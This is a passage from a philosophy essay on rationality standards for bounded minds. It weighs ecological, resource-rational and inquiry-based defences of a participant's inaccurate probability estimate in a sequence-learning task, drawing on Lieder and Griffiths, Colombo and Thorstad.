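The case of F and G allows a rough comparison between the count, which gives G a probability of zero, and a blurred expectation that stays at 0.095. If 90% of pairs in a cluster are again linked, the average squared error after five visits to F is 0.030 for the count and 0.011 for the blurred expectation. After twenty visits, it is 0.004 for the count and 0.009 for the blurred expectation. The blurred expectation is more accurate for about the first fifteen visits, or 225 trials, and the count is more accurate after that.

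On this view, the participant has a good rule that stops being useful in one unusually long and stable sequence. Everyday sequences may seldom last long enough for counting to become as accurate as the rule, and in many real networks two events with a common neighbour are often linked to each other. By the same calculation, the rule would not suit people's environment if most unseen links in everyday clusters do not exist, or if people usually see each event hundreds of times before its successors change. Either finding would count against the defence.

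Ecological rationality also has a tractability problem. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* argues that people can easily apply simple rules, but that a process guaranteed to produce a good enough toolbox of rules would need astronomical resources. If "ought" implies "can", then a norm can require people to apply a given rule, but it is not obvious that it can require them to have the right rules.

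### When saving effort is a justification

A resource-rational theorist can accept that the expectation of G is inaccurate and still call it reasonable if correcting it would take more effort than it is worth. Raising β from 0.30 to 1 would lower the participant's probability for G after F from 0.095 to 0.058. Average surprise across the network would fall from 2.63 to 2.26 bits, which would save about 12 ms per event at 32 ms per bit. But picking out the right memory would take about 1.7 more bits of selection at every step.

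This trade-off makes sense only if avoiding one bit of surprise is worth more than about 4.6 bits of selection. Nobody has measured the relative value of the two. Until someone does, the claim that the participant is economising is a hypothesis and cannot yet justify what the participant does. Lieder and Griffiths likewise say that a resource-rational procedure can serve as a standard for reasoning only once researchers have established the limits on which it depends.

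Critics call this kind of defence "Panglossian", after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believed that everything is for the best. According to *Mind, rationality, and cognition*, Panglossians explain away failures of reasoning as random slips, limits on computation, use of the wrong standard or a different understanding of the task. All four excuses could be made for the participant. The article accepts the label for itself, because it objects to researchers choosing a standard and then listing people's departures from it. But if such excuses can be made for every possible expectation, they can't show that the participant's is reasonable.

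Colombo asks what would give a resource-rational standard its authority. Philosophers have several arguments for obeying the rules of probability. One is that if your probabilities break the rules, someone can offer you bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. Another is that some other set of beliefs would then be more accurate whatever happened.

These arguments do not help much here, because the participant's probabilities for what follows F add up to 1 and so break no rule. The arguments therefore cannot be used to choose between an expectation of 0.095 and one of zero. Colombo also sees no obvious way to extend them to the cost of thinking.

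If the standard rested instead on survival and reproduction, researchers would have to show that people whose thinking is closer to the resource-rational optimum survive and reproduce more successfully. Calculating that the procedure is optimal under the same costs would be circular. Colombo also asks how far from the optimum someone must be to count as irrational, since Lieder and Griffiths allow people to use rough rules even when choosing their rules.

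### Judging the inquiry instead of the belief

Philosophers have developed related standards for people with limited minds. Lieder and Griffiths count Icard's "boundedly rational analysis" among the variations of their principle. In the doctoral dissertation *Inquiry Under Bounds*, Thorstad (2020) argues that when people break the rules of logic, probability or decision theory, it is often better to blame the theory than the person. Thorstad sees many apparent failures as rational inquiry by people with limited abilities.

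Thorstad's later book, *Inquiry under bounds*, calls its position the reason-responsive consequentialist view. Roughly, the view holds that the consequences of an inquiry give people reasons to conduct it in one way rather than another, and that rational inquirers respond to those reasons. *Inquiry under bounds (Part 1)*, which introduces the book, counts both internal limits (people's limited abilities and the costs of using them) and external ones (environments they did not choose) as relevant.

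A theory of inquiry evaluates what people do to find things out, such as how long they look and what they try to remember. The participant's inquiry can therefore be judged separately from the resulting belief. The evidence from a hundred visits does not support an expectation of 0.095, so the evidentialist can be right about the belief. The participant may still have been right not to track the order of events more carefully, because nobody asked them to learn it and the reward would have been a few milliseconds per key press.

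The second verdict could change even if the evidence stayed the same. Suppose the experimenter pauses the sequence at F and offers $100 for correctly saying whether G can ever come next. The participant now has a reason to think back over the many visits to F, and a quick "yes" based on a feeling that the two events belong together would be careless. If the participant thinks hard and still seems to remember F leading to G, answering "yes" will be just as wrong but much harder to call irrational.
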